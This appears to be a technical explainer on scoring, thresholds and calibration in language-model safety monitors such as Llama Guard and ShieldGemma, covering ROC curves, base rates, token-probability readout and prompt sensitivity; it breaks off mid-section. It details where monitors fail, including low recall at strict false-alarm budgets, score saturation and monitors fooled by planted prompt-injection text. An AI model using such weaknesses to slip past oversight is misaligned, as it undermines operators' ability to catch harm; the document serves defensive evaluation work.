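# Scores, thresholds and abstention in AI monitors built from language models

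## What is a monitor's score, and what does a threshold decide?

An AI monitor is a model that reads what a user or an AI system writes or does and judges whether it is harmful. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents (systems that act through tools such as a web browser) use monitors, which can check the user's request before the main model answers it, the reply before the user sees it, or the steps an agent takes. Many monitors are language models. A guard model is a language model that a developer has fine-tuned for this job, or trained further on examples labelled harmful or harmless. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison run in partnership with NVIDIA, covers Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and NVIDIA's own Nemotron models, among others.

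*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a monitor's task. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot replies that they should go to the zoo and steal one. The guard model receives this conversation, a numbered list of forbidden categories, and an instruction about whose words to judge. It labels the user's question "safe" and the chatbot's reply "unsafe", followed by the code for criminal planning.

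A program can block the reply based on that one word, but the word does not show how close the call was. Every monitor misses some harmful cases and flags some harmless ones, and making it stricter reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. Artificial Analysis suggests that a creative-writing tool should lean towards letting things pass and a child-safety product towards stopping them. If the monitor gives only a verdict, both products get the balance of errors that its training happened to produce, and almost the only way to change that balance is to switch models. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents its two model sizes roughly as such a choice, with the small one, which wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless cases, for routine traffic and the larger one, which misses 7.7% of harmful cases, for higher-risk uses. An operator who wants a balance between the two needs a numerical score as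 well as the verdict.

### From a word to a number

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary; the higher the logit, the more likely that token is to come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

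For a monitor, the tokens of interest are the label tokens, those that carry the verdict. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, apply softmax to the label tokens alone. If *u* is the logit of "unsafe" and *s* the logit of "safe", then

p(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u − s))

The difference *u* − *s* is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the "unsafe" probability to the "safe" probability. If the logits are *u* = 2.0 and *s* = 0.5, the log-odds are 1.5 and the probability of "unsafe" is 0.82. Either number can serve as the monitor's score, which is the number it assigns to a case, with higher scores for cases more likely to be harmful.

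There are other ways to produce a score. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), monitors grade how suspicious an agent's behaviour is on a scale from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of several grades. Other detectors compute a score from a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it produces while processing text. Thresholds work the same way for all of these scores.

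### What the threshold fixes

The threshold is the score at or above which the system flags a case. The operator decides what to do with a flagged case, such as blocking the request or sending it to a human reviewer. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), the guard model rescores the answer after each new sentence, and generation stops as soon as the score reaches the threshold.

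A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its recall is the share of harmful cases it flags. The miss rate is one minus recall. Each threshold gives one false-positive rate and one recall, and this pair is called the monitor's operating point.

A bare verdict has an operating point as well. If the model simply outputs the likelier of two label tokens, the word "unsafe" appears when its probability exceeds 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5 whether or not anybody picked it. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, measured where this left an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had fine-tuned to write out its reasoning before the verdict. Averaged over nine safety test sets, it flagged 76.9% of harmful cases and 15.3% of harmless ones. Few public services could turn away one harmless request in seven, and Chegini and colleagues put the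 tolerable rate in deployment at often below 1%. When they raised the threshold until only 1% of harmless cases were flagged, recall fell to 13.8%. So a monitor with a respectable verdict turned out to be nearly useless at the setting an operator would actually want. (Part of the trouble was that reasoning pushed the scores towards the two ends of the scale.)

A false-alarm budget is the highest false-positive rate an operator will accept. To find the matching threshold, the operator scores a sample of harmless cases, sorts the scores, and sets the threshold where the share of cases flagged equals the budget. With 1,000 harmless cases and a budget of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, barring ties.

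The rates are just as simple to count, but people get them wrong. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked 21 reported operating points for guardrails based on text similarity. The public code had calculated these by interpolating between thresholds instead of counting flagged cases. For one classifier, the reported false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 was 50%, but the classifier had flagged only 23 of 1,500 harmless cases, or 1.5%.

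### The curve and the area under it

A monitor's ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis as the threshold changes. When the threshold is above every score, the monitor flags nothing, which puts it at the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, recall goes up a step each time it passes a harmful case's score, and the false-positive rate goes up a step each time it passes a harmless case's score. The resulting staircase ends at the top right corner, where the monitor flags everything. A good monitor's curve climbs steeply at the left edge, while the curve of a monitor that guesses at random follows the diagonal.

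Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This equals the chance that a randomly drawn harmful case has a higher score than a randomly drawn harmless one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the scores rank cases no better than chance.

AUROC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, but operators with heavy traffic can use only very low rates. The part of the plot below a 1% false-positive rate has an area of 0.01, so a monitor that caught nothing at those rates and everything at higher ones would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

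Real monitors are less extreme, but the gap is large. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, ran four existing safety classifiers on one test set:

| Classifier | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Latent Guard (reads activations) | 0.959 | 57.6% |
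| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 30.4% |

From top to bottom, AUROC drops by only 0.059, while recall drops by 69 percentage points. The exact recall figures deserve some caution because the test set held only 750 harmless prompts, so the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the seven or eight that scored highest. The prompts were also single, cleanly formatted English requests, which probably inflated all four results.

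Both measures give the same order in that table, but a detector with a higher AUROC can catch fewer attacks at a given budget. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that work from a model's internal signals against twelve families of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to produce what it would normally refuse. The detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.962, caught 17.4% of attacks at a 1% budget. On the same underlying model, a plain linear classifier had a lower AUROC, 0.938, but caught 41.6%, the best result of any internal detector at that budget.

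A small change in the threshold can change recall sharply. For one detector and one attack family, recall was 11.4% at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at a rate of 7.6%, because nearly all of those attacks scored just below the higher threshold. The AUROC of 0.942 did not reveal this jump.

Monitors of agents have the same problem. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports one with an AUROC of 0.957 that caught 64% of positive cases under a 5% budget, below the study's preset requirement of 80%.

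### A million requests a day

The reason to insist on a false-positive rate of 1% or less is the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. If a service gets a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 of the attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 0.9% of the 10,089 daily flags are attacks, so a reviewer would open about 112 cases for each attack found.

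In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of flags that are truly harmful, known as precision, is

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

When *b* is tiny, flagged harmless cases make up most of the denominator, so extra recall hardly improves precision. In the example, raising recall from 90% to 100% adds ten true flags to ten thousand others. For half of the flags to be true at 90% recall, the monitor could flag at most one in about 11,000 harmless requests.

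Most test sets look nothing like this. In the comparison by Artificial Analysis, about 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot requests, are toxic. In XSTest, a set of hand-written prompts, 200 of 450 are unsafe. Wrongly flagging just one of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest gives a false-positive rate of 0.4%, so an operator cannot use a set of that size to determine whether a monitor flags one harmless request in a thousand or one in ten thousand.

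A benchmark's base rate can also make a monitor look much better than it would in traffic where attacks are rarer. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue behaviour by AI agents, reports a language-model monitor with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate. About 60% of the monitor's alerts are real at the benchmark's base rate of 8.1%, which the paper calls realistic and which may be so for some agents. On the million daily requests above, the same monitor would catch 95 attacks and raise about 56,000 false alarms a day, a precision of 0.17%.

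This is also a reason to be wary of F1, a popular metric that is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The monitor with 90% recall and 1% false positives has an F1 of 0.94 on a test set that is half harmful and 0.02 on the million requests, even though the monitor is the same. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* leaves out F1 for this reason. It treats reviewers' time as fixed and reports recall within a false-alarm budget of 10%. That budget may suit a small number of agent runs, but for a public chatbot it would allow 100,000 false alarms per million requests.

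### Ranking and calibration

People ask two different things of a score. One is that harmful cases score above harmless ones, which is ranking. The other is that the probabilities match what happens, so that among cases with a score of 0.8, about 80% really are harmful. That is calibration. A made-up example with five requests, one of them harmful, shows that the two can come apart:

| Request | Truth | Monitor A | Monitor B |
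|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 2 | harmless | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 3 | harmless | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| 4 | harmless | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | harmless | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Monitor A ranks the five requests perfectly, so a threshold of 0.96 catches the harmful one and nothing else. But its scores are far too high as probabilities, since they put the chance of harm at 90% or more for every request when only one in five is harmful. At the default threshold of 0.5, it flags all five. Monitor B is perfectly calibrated on these cases, because exactly 20% of the requests it scores at 0.20 are harmful, but its scores can't separate the harmful request from the harmless ones.

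To meet a false-alarm budget, an operator needs only the ranking of the scores. Any transformation that preserves their order, such as halving all the log-odds, leaves the ROC curve unchanged, and the operator only has to adjust the threshold to match. Calibration matters when someone treats the score as a probability, for instance when a reviewer reads "0.97" as near-certainty, or when an operator sets the threshold by weighing the harm of a miss against that of a false alarm.

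WildGuard is a real example of something like monitor A. Liu and colleagues tested it on a set of jailbreak prompts and found an F1 of 92.8%, the best of the guard models they compared on that set, but an average gap of 34.9 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Its verdicts on these prompts were mostly good despite its poorly calibrated probabilities, although F1 at a fixed threshold is not quite a measure of ranking.

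### Where the practice came from

Thresholds on a label token's probability are older than today's kind of guard model. OpenAI once offered developers a content filter, a language model that output a single token, 0, 1 or 2, with 2 for unsafe text. Developers were to accept a 2 only if its log-probability was above −0.355, a probability of about 70%. *OpenAI JS content filter*, code shared by aliyeysides and last active in April 2022, includes that threshold and a reminder to check that OpenAI had not changed it.

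The rule confused people. In *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Osho asked why the filter had labelled a list of animals unsafe. The log-probability was −0.3544, which put the probability about four hundredths of a percentage point over the threshold. One user read the threshold backwards and assured Osho that the text was fine, and another had to explain that a higher log-probability meant more danger.

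In December 2023, Inan and colleagues at Meta made the method a standard part of guard models. They built Llama Guard by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to begin its output with "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token in the model's vocabulary, and took the score from the probability of that first token. The score let them compare Llama Guard with two commercial moderation services across all thresholds. They could compare it with GPT-4 and Microsoft's Azure service only at fixed thresholds, because GPT-4 gave them only a verdict and Azure returned a whole number from 0 to 6 for severity. The model card for Llama Guard 3, reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, describes the same score.

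Meta's documentation left the final decision to users: "Model users can then make binary decisions by applying a desired threshold". In *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ctdfuji quoted this passage and asked for code. Another user posted code that printed 0.9747 beside "unsafe" for a reply urging someone who felt low to go and get drunk, and 0.9998 beside "safe" for a reply about closing a program in Linux. The harmless reply got the higher number because the code printed the probability of whichever token was most likely. The user who posted the code added that this number probably could not be used with a threshold.

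## How is a score read from a model that answers in words?

A program gets a score from a language model by stopping it just before the verdict and reading the probabilities of the possible next tokens. The calculation takes one line, and most mistakes come from reading probabilities at the wrong position or for the wrong tokens.

### Getting to the verdict

The prompt sets the form of the model's answer. Llama Guard's prompt contains the policy, the conversation and an instruction about whose words to judge, as in the tiger example. Inan and colleagues end it with an output format that puts "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any violated categories on the second. The prompt in *ShieldGemma* (2024) instead asks Google's guard model of that name a question, and tells it to answer "Yes" or "No" before giving its reasons. Because the verdict comes first, a program can read it without waiting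 for the rest, and the reasons cannot influence the score.

A language model gives probabilities only for the next token, so the text it is given must end exactly where the verdict would begin. The Llama Guard 3 model card that Microsoft Azure reproduces takes the score from the first token, but LuisVasquezBSC points out in *Tutorial*, a Hugging Face post, that the model starts every answer with a blank line. Anyone who follows the card literally gets the probability of that blank line, which doesn't measure harm. Like the code posted for ctdfuji, a ready-made function that people recommended for reading the score gives no figure for "unsafe" when the model answers "safe".

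LuisVasquezBSC solves this by adding the blank line to the end of the prompt, so that the next token is the verdict. The code then looks up the probability of "unsafe", whether or not the model would have chosen that word. For an exchange about closing a program in Linux, the code returns a probability of 0.00004.

The same method works for general-purpose models. In *Safety-Flag* (July 2026), a benchmark of content moderators, Hu asks such models for a short structured record in which option (A) flags the content and option (B) does not. Hu supplies the opening of the record as fixed text and reads the probabilities of the two options where the letter belongs.

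This takes a single forward pass, or one run of the text through the network, and the model generates no text. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) describes a labelling system at LinkedIn that uses this readout at large scale instead of generated answers. Each item gets its own prompt, so its score cannot depend on the other items in the batch.

### Renormalising over the labels

The last step is the softmax over the label tokens alone, as before. In terms of the model's ordinary next-token probabilities,

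score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

log-odds = ln P(unsafe) − ln P(safe) = *u* − *s*

where *u* and *s* are again the two logits. The second line holds because softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum, which cancels.

Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.16 and "safe" 0.72, and spreads the remaining 0.12 over all other tokens. The score is 0.16 / 0.88 = 0.18, and the log-odds are ln(0.16 / 0.72) = −1.50. Two common shortcuts are to use the raw probability of "unsafe", which is 0.16, or one minus the probability of "safe", which is 0.28. With a threshold of 0.20, only the last would flag the case, so a threshold chosen for one version of the score can be wrong for another.

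The missing 0.12 went to tokens other than the labels. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of multiple-choice tests, lists whitespace, punctuation and the opening words of reasoning among such tokens. Renormalising discards this probability, which is usually right, since a stray space is not evidence of harm. But it can also hide a failure. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.02 and "safe" 0.01, the score is 0.67, even though the model had a 97% chance of writing something else. The total probability of the labels is worth logging next to the score, and a low total is a reason to check the prompt.

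A general-purpose model's first-token probabilities may not match the answer it writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two in instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests). They often disagreed, and the paper highlights sensitive questions, where the model is likely to refuse. Most of the material a monitor reads is sensitive. The mismatch should be less common in a guard model trained to begin its answer with the label.

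When a monitor reasons before it gives a verdict, its score can't be read from the first output token, because that token is part of the reasoning. Hu therefore reads the score of one such model after the reasoning ends. The score depends on the reasoning the model wrote, so another run could produce different reasoning and a different score.

### Labels with several spellings or several tokens

A tokenizer can treat "Yes", "yes", "YES" and "Yes" with a leading space as different tokens. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026), which uses language models to judge solutions to mathematics problems, adds up the probabilities of all tokens that spell YES, does the same for NO, and then renormalises. Counting only one spelling can change the verdict. If "Yes" has probability 0.30, "Yes" with a leading space 0.25 and "No" 0.40, a program that counts only the first spelling of "Yes" computes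 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43, while the correct score is 0.55 / 0.95 = 0.58. The program has to add probabilities rather than logits, because adding logits would multiply their exponentials.

Inan and colleagues used the labels "safe" and "unsafe", which were single tokens, but longer labels can span several. The Llama models in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) split SUPPORTS into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and REFUTES into "REF" and "UTES". The probability of such a label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Reading only the first token can mislead, because "S" also begins many other words and its probability includes theirs. In rare cases, the most likely first token belonged to one label, but the other label was more likely as a whole.

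When there are many labels, a program can arrange them as a tree. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) does this with labels such as "card_arrived", "card_declined" and "card_in_transit", which start the same way and then branch. At each branching point, the method applies softmax only to the tokens that continue some label, and it multiplies the resulting probabilities along each path. The probabilities of the complete labels then add up to one, but each branching point requires an extra forward pass. A monitor with two possible verdicts can avoid these extra passes by using labels that are single tokens in its own tokenizer.

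Some software uses constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the required format and rescales the probabilities of the tokens that are left. If only "safe" and "unsafe" are left, the rescaled probabilities equal the renormalised score, but they hide how much probability the model gave to other tokens, which would have served as a warning. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) therefore runs the finished text through the model again without the constraint and takes the probabilities from that second pass. For answers of several tokens, it uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that long answers don't score low just because they are long. This mean is usable as a confidence score, but it is no longer the probability of the answer.

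### Missing tokens and rounding

Anyone who runs an open model can see every logit. Companies that sell access to a model often return values for only the most likely tokens, or for none. Gulati and Wunder mention a commercial interface with a limit of 20 tokens. When a model is nearly certain of "unsafe", unrelated tokens may fill the rest of the list and leave out "safe", so the program doesn't get the second number it needs.

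*MoVa* (2025), a method for classifying the moral values in a text, gives a label a probability of 0 if it is missing from the list of most likely tokens, and gives the other label a probability of 1. All cases missing the same label therefore get the same score, and no threshold can separate them. However, the missing label can't be more likely than the last token on the list, which limits how far the true score can be from 0 or 1. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.98, "safe" is missing, and the twentieth and last token has a probability of 0.0001, the true score for "unsafe" is between about 0.9999 and 1.

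Liu and Zhao (2026) were more careful in *Memory Is a Derivation*. They asked models whether an AI agent's stored memory follows from its earlier conversations, and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the 100 most likely tokens. If neither label was among them, they counted the case as a scoring error and dropped it, rather than giving it a score of 0.5. If only one label was missing, they kept the score but counted the case separately. For Gemma-4-31B, between 84% and 99% of the scores had one label missing. They then recovered the exact probabilities for 120 of that model's cases. The losing label had a median probability of one in ten billion, and none of the 120 verdicts changed. However, an operator who wanted a stricter threshold would still have found most cases tied.

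Rounding produces ties too. In the usual 32-bit number format, log-odds of 20 and of 30 both turn into a probability of exactly 1. The format is far finer near 0, so a score like 0.00004 can still be told apart from 0. Rounding therefore erases differences among the cases that look most harmful, which is where an operator who can allow few false alarms has to put the threshold. Liu and Zhao set their thresholds on the log-odds instead, because log-odds rank cases in the same order as probabilities and keep near-ties apart.

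Shorter number formats make the rounding worse. LuisVasquezBSC's code loads Llama Guard 3 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. A program that also stored its probabilities in that format would round a probability to 1 whenever its log-odds were above about 6.2. The logits are coarse too, since bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are an eighth apart. Google's *shieldgemma-2b*, a model card with sample code, shows an example score of 0.73105854, which is almost exactly the probability for log-odds of 1. The log-odds are probably this close to a whole number because the logits moved in steps.

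Exponentials of large logits can also exceed the largest number the computer can store. *JET* (2026) gives the standard fix, which is to first subtract the largest logit from all the logits and to keep the logarithm of the probability. The subtraction does not change the result.

The same prompt can get different scores on different runs. Liu and Zhao ran every job twice. On a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, the log-odds typically differed by 0.2 to 0.5 between runs, so a case that close to the threshold could get a different decision the second time. On ordinary models the difference was about 0.00000001.

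### One verdict, many questions, or a grade

Llama Guard gives one verdict for a whole policy, so one forward pass is enough to score it. Scoring a single category takes more work because the model writes category codes only after it has written "unsafe", which makes the probability of a code conditional on that verdict. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.18 and the code for violent crime then has a probability of 0.50, the probability that the model flags the case and names violent crime first is 0.09. The code might also come second in the list. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) handles this by following many possible continuations, adding up the probabilities of those that contain the code, and abandoning any branch whose probability falls below one in ten million.

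Inan and colleagues use a simpler method, putting a single category in the prompt and reading the first token as usual. This works because they trained the model to judge only by the categories in the prompt. In some training examples, they deleted the violated categories from the policy and changed the correct answer to "safe".

ShieldGemma uses one policy per prompt from the start. The prompt contains a single principle, such as a ban on hate speech, and asks whether the user's question or the chatbot's reply violates it. With L for the log-probability of each answer, the formula is

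score = (e^(L_yes/T) + α) / (e^(L_yes/T) + e^(L_no/T) + 2α)

*T* is a temperature, and values above 1 make scores less extreme. The constant α pulls the score towards 0.5, most strongly when "Yes" and "No" have little combined probability. With *T* = 1 and α = 0.1, the worked example above (0.16 against 0.72) moves from 0.18 to 0.24. The doubtful case with 0.02 against 0.01 drops from 0.67 to 0.52, which seems fair because the model was going to write something else. However, Google's team set *T* to 1 and α to 0 in its published tests, which reduces the formula to plain renormalisation.

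The team uses the highest score across all the harms as the overall score. Separate questions let an operator set a threshold for each policy, so a sexual-health service could relax one and keep the others. But they require one forward pass per policy and create more chances for a false alarm. If six questions each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, a monitor that uses the highest score will wrongly flag between 1% and 6%, depending on how much the mistakes overlap. Google kept this design for ShieldGemma 2, which classifies images and, according to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, also returns the probability of "Yes" or "No" for a policy in the prompt.

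The software around a model can discard the score. Mozilla.ai publishes a library that gives many guard models a common interface. The library's *ShieldGemma* page describes a score taken from the "Yes" and "No" logits, but its Llama Guard page states that users get the verdict and the categories without a score.

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two labels with a scale of numbers, by default 0 to 100. One prompt has the model grade how malicious a request is, and the program reads the logits of the number tokens. It applies softmax to these logits alone and averages the numbers, weighted by their probabilities. A second prompt has the model grade how benign the request is. The program reverses that grade to match the first scale, then averages the two.

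In a made-up example on a shorter scale from 0 to 9, the model rates a request's maliciousness by assigning a probability of 50% to 8, 30% to 7 and 20% to 2, which gives an average of 6.5. For benignness, it assigns 60% to 3 and 40% to 1, which gives an average of 2.2. Subtracting this from 9 reverses the scale and gives 6.8. The final score is the mean of 6.5 and 6.8, which is 6.65. The system blocks the request because this is above the default threshold, the middle of the scale, which is 4.5 here. The actual method also drops the least likely numbers before averaging. Each number has to be a single token, and Zhang and colleagues report that this held for all the numbers they used.

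The prompt also contains example requests with grades attached, which show the model what the numbers mean. Zhang and colleagues tested what each part contributes:

| Version | Attacks let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Without graded examples | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| Without the benignness prompt | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Without the maliciousness prompt | 48.5% | 0.2% |

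The table supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the examples and both prompts are essential. In every row, one error went up and the other went down, which also happens when scores shift along the scale while the threshold stays in the middle. A shorter version with its own threshold might do much better than it does in the table, and only a comparison at equal false-positive rates would show whether it does.

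The method missed fewer attacks when the scale had more numbers. It missed 11.1% of attacks with two numbers, 2.5% with 101 and 2.2% with 1,000, so most of the improvement had come by 101 numbers.

When models grade on a number scale, they favour certain numbers whatever the text. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had models rate the coherence of texts from 2 to 6. Two Llama models tended to answer 4, and Qwen 2.5 models tended to answer 2. The weighted average reduces this bias a little. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that it usually agreed with reference ratings better than the single most likely grade did, but that the best range for the scale varied by model and dataset. The average adds little when a model reasons before grading, because the probabilities then tend to concentrate on one number (*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge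 Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, 2025).

### When the interface hides the probabilities

Some companies return only a model's text, without token probabilities. Access varies even within the same family of models. Inan and colleagues got only verdicts from GPT-4 in 2023, but a year later the ShieldGemma team could read the log-probability of its first output token. Hu could read log-probabilities from gpt-4.1-mini but not from gpt-5.4-mini, a reasoning model whose interface does not return them.

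The easiest substitute is to ask the model how confident it is. Hu's prompt asks for a confidence from 1 to 10 along with each verdict. The confidence applies to whichever verdict the model gave, so a program must convert it before using it as a score. For example, an "unsafe" with confidence 8 becomes 0.8, and a "safe" with confidence 8 becomes 0.2. Ten grades and two verdicts allow at most 20 different scores, which may be too few for an operator who wants to flag exactly 1% of harmless cases. In Hu's tests, stated confidence was useful but identified errors less well than token probabilities did for all six general-purpose models.

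Asking a model for its confidence can also change its answer. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* adds a field in which the model states the probability that its answer is correct. Because the extra field alters what the model writes, the study generated and graded the answers with the field separately. They were 80% accurate, compared with 81% without the field, so the effect was small in that case.

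The other substitute is to ask for the verdict many times at a temperature of 1, at which the model draws tokens according to its own probabilities. As the number of samples grows, the share of "unsafe" answers approaches the score. (At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so repeating the question adds little.) Five samples allow only six different scores. A case with a true score of 0.18 gets five "safe" answers 37% of the time, and it then looks the same as a case with a true score of zero. Around a score of 0.99, even 100 samples leave a standard error of one percentage point.

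A sampled grade carries more information than a sampled verdict. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) drew five grades for each text and found that their mean agreed with human ratings better than their median, their majority, or the single grade the model gave when it always chose the most likely token. For a monitor that reasons before answering, sampling has an advantage over the token score because it also averages over different lines of reasoning. However, each sample requires a full written answer.

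### Wording is part of the instrument

Two operators can use the same model, labels and formula and still get different scores because they phrased the policy differently. Hu tested this on all twelve combinations of four general-purpose models and three sets of test items. For each combination, Hu checked whether the model's false-alarm rate was higher or lower than its miss rate, and whether this stayed the same when the prompt changed. One change reworded the policy. The other swapped the option letters, so that (B) meant "flag" and (A) meant "do not flag".

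Rewording kept the direction in 11 of the 12 combinations. Swapping the letters reversed it in four, all of them with Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B. Some of the rates behind these counts, with false alarms before the slash and misses after it:

| Model and test set | Original prompt | Policy reworded | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 49% / 1% | 33% / 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildGuard | 12% / 27% | 13% / 30% | 6% / 33% |
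| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 30% / 6% | 4% / 46% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3% / 80% | 6% / 50% | 73% / 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B, XSTest | 9% / 16% | 14% / 4% | 5% / 25% |

Eleven of the twelve combinations count as stable, but that count understates how much the rewording can change error rates. Llama-3.1-8B counts as stable on XSTest because its false alarms outnumber its misses under every prompt, yet the rewording cut its false-alarm rate by 48 percentage points. The one combination that reversed, in the last row, changed much less. Each set has only about 100 harmless and 100 harmful items, so small differences in the table mean little, but a jump from 3% to 73% is too large for sampling error to explain.

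Hu attributes the reversals to a leftover bias towards one answer position. Consistent with a bias towards (B), OLMo-2-7B seldom flagged anything on Ethics when flagging meant choosing (A) and flagged most things when it meant choosing (B). If the bias adds a constant *b* to the log-odds of one letter, then a case with underlying log-odds *h* gets *h* + *b* under one order and *h* − *b* under the other. The average of the two is *h*, so running a second forward pass with the letters swapped and averaging the results removes a bias of this simple kind.

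The effect of rewording the question is harder to correct. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) gave 15 versions of the same question to seven models that judge images together with text. Every version asked for the same label as the first token of the answer. An input's score still varied across the versions, with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 depending on the model and test set. Inputs whose scores varied more were misclassified more often.

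A new wording does not always shift every case's score by the same amount, so an operator cannot always correct for it by moving the threshold. For two of the seven models, the version that had given the best probabilities on training data had an AUROC below 0.5 in evaluation, which is worse than chance, and no choice of threshold can fix that. Averaging the scores of all 15 versions gave better probabilities than the best single version in 13 of 14 combinations of model and test set. Three versions were typically enough to get 60% of the improvement over a middling single version. Each version requires another forward pass.

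A score is therefore specific to a particular model, tokenizer, prompt and fixed opening text, and software updates can change any of these without notice. When Gulati and Wunder replay a judging prompt to record the model's internal activations, their program checks that all four match those used for the recorded verdict and stops if they don't. A monitor could run the same check before comparing a score with a threshold.

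## Why do some scores leave no room to choose a threshold?

A threshold can separate two cases only if their scores differ. If a monitor's scores cluster at the ends of the scale, which is known as saturation, an operator may find that every threshold either exceeds the false-alarm budget or catches very little. Saturation often appears when a monitor reasons in writing before giving its verdict.

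### The limit that ties set

Suppose a monitor grades cases from 1 to 10, 3% of harmless cases get a 10, and the false-positive budget is 1%. A threshold of 10 flags 3% of harmless cases, which is three times the budget, and any higher threshold flags nothing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* gives the general rule that if a share φ of harmless cases has the highest score, every threshold that flags anything has a false-positive rate of at least φ.

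The operator could flag a random third of the 10s. If 60% of harmful cases also score 10, this would meet the budget with a recall of 20%. But the operator would then be choosing at random between requests with the same score, and most operators would rather have a better score. A straight line on a ROC curve from the bottom left corner to the first real operating point assumes this kind of random choice.

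A monitor's lowest achievable false-positive rate can be far above any sensible budget. The benchmark includes prompt injections, instructions that an attacker plants in material an agent reads, such as an email. In the harmless runs, the agent reads the planted instruction and refuses it. One monitor, which judged the intent of the whole conversation, could not get its false-positive rate below 63%. Another, which judged only the text from the user and the tools, could not get below 86%. Both monitors already averaged five grades to produce each score.

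Finer grades would not have helped these two monitors, because their AUROCs were 0.52 and 0.51, hardly better than guessing. Their scores reflected the planted text, which was there whether or not the agent obeyed it. With a prompt about the agent's current action instead, a monitor given the same full conversation had an AUROC of 0.985 and caught 99.7% of harmful runs within the 10% budget. Many harmless cases at the top score can therefore mean that the monitor is measuring the wrong thing.

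A monitor's design can also cause harmless runs to pile up at the top score. In another version of the monitor, one model read the untrusted content and summarised it for a second model, which gave the verdict. In the benchmark's other test, where a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, this version gave about a quarter of harmless runs the top score. A follow-up check found that this was mostly because the summary primed the second model to see harm.

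Long agent runs make ties at the top score more likely. These monitors score a run message by message and flag it as soon as one score reaches the threshold, so the run's score is effectively its highest message score. If each harmless message independently had a 0.1% chance of scoring 10, a run of 30 harmless messages would have about a 3% chance of containing at least one 10.

Ties are most extreme when the monitor gives only a "yes" or "no". As Gulati and Wunder point out, a sampled verdict is a one-bit version of the token score. It still has a valid AUROC, but so many outputs tie that most of the ranking information is lost. A grade from 1 to 10 has the same problem to a lesser degree. The probability-weighted average of the grades, which *TrustJudge* (2025) uses to make language models grade more consistently, can break ties among the 10s if the model still gives some probability to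 other grades, but after written reasoning it often doesn't.

### What reasoning does to recall

Chegini and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning on two tasks. One was safety, where the model judges whether a user's request or a chatbot's reply is harmful. The other was hallucination detection, where it judges whether an answer is faithful to its source documents. They used nine test sets for safety and six for hallucination detection.

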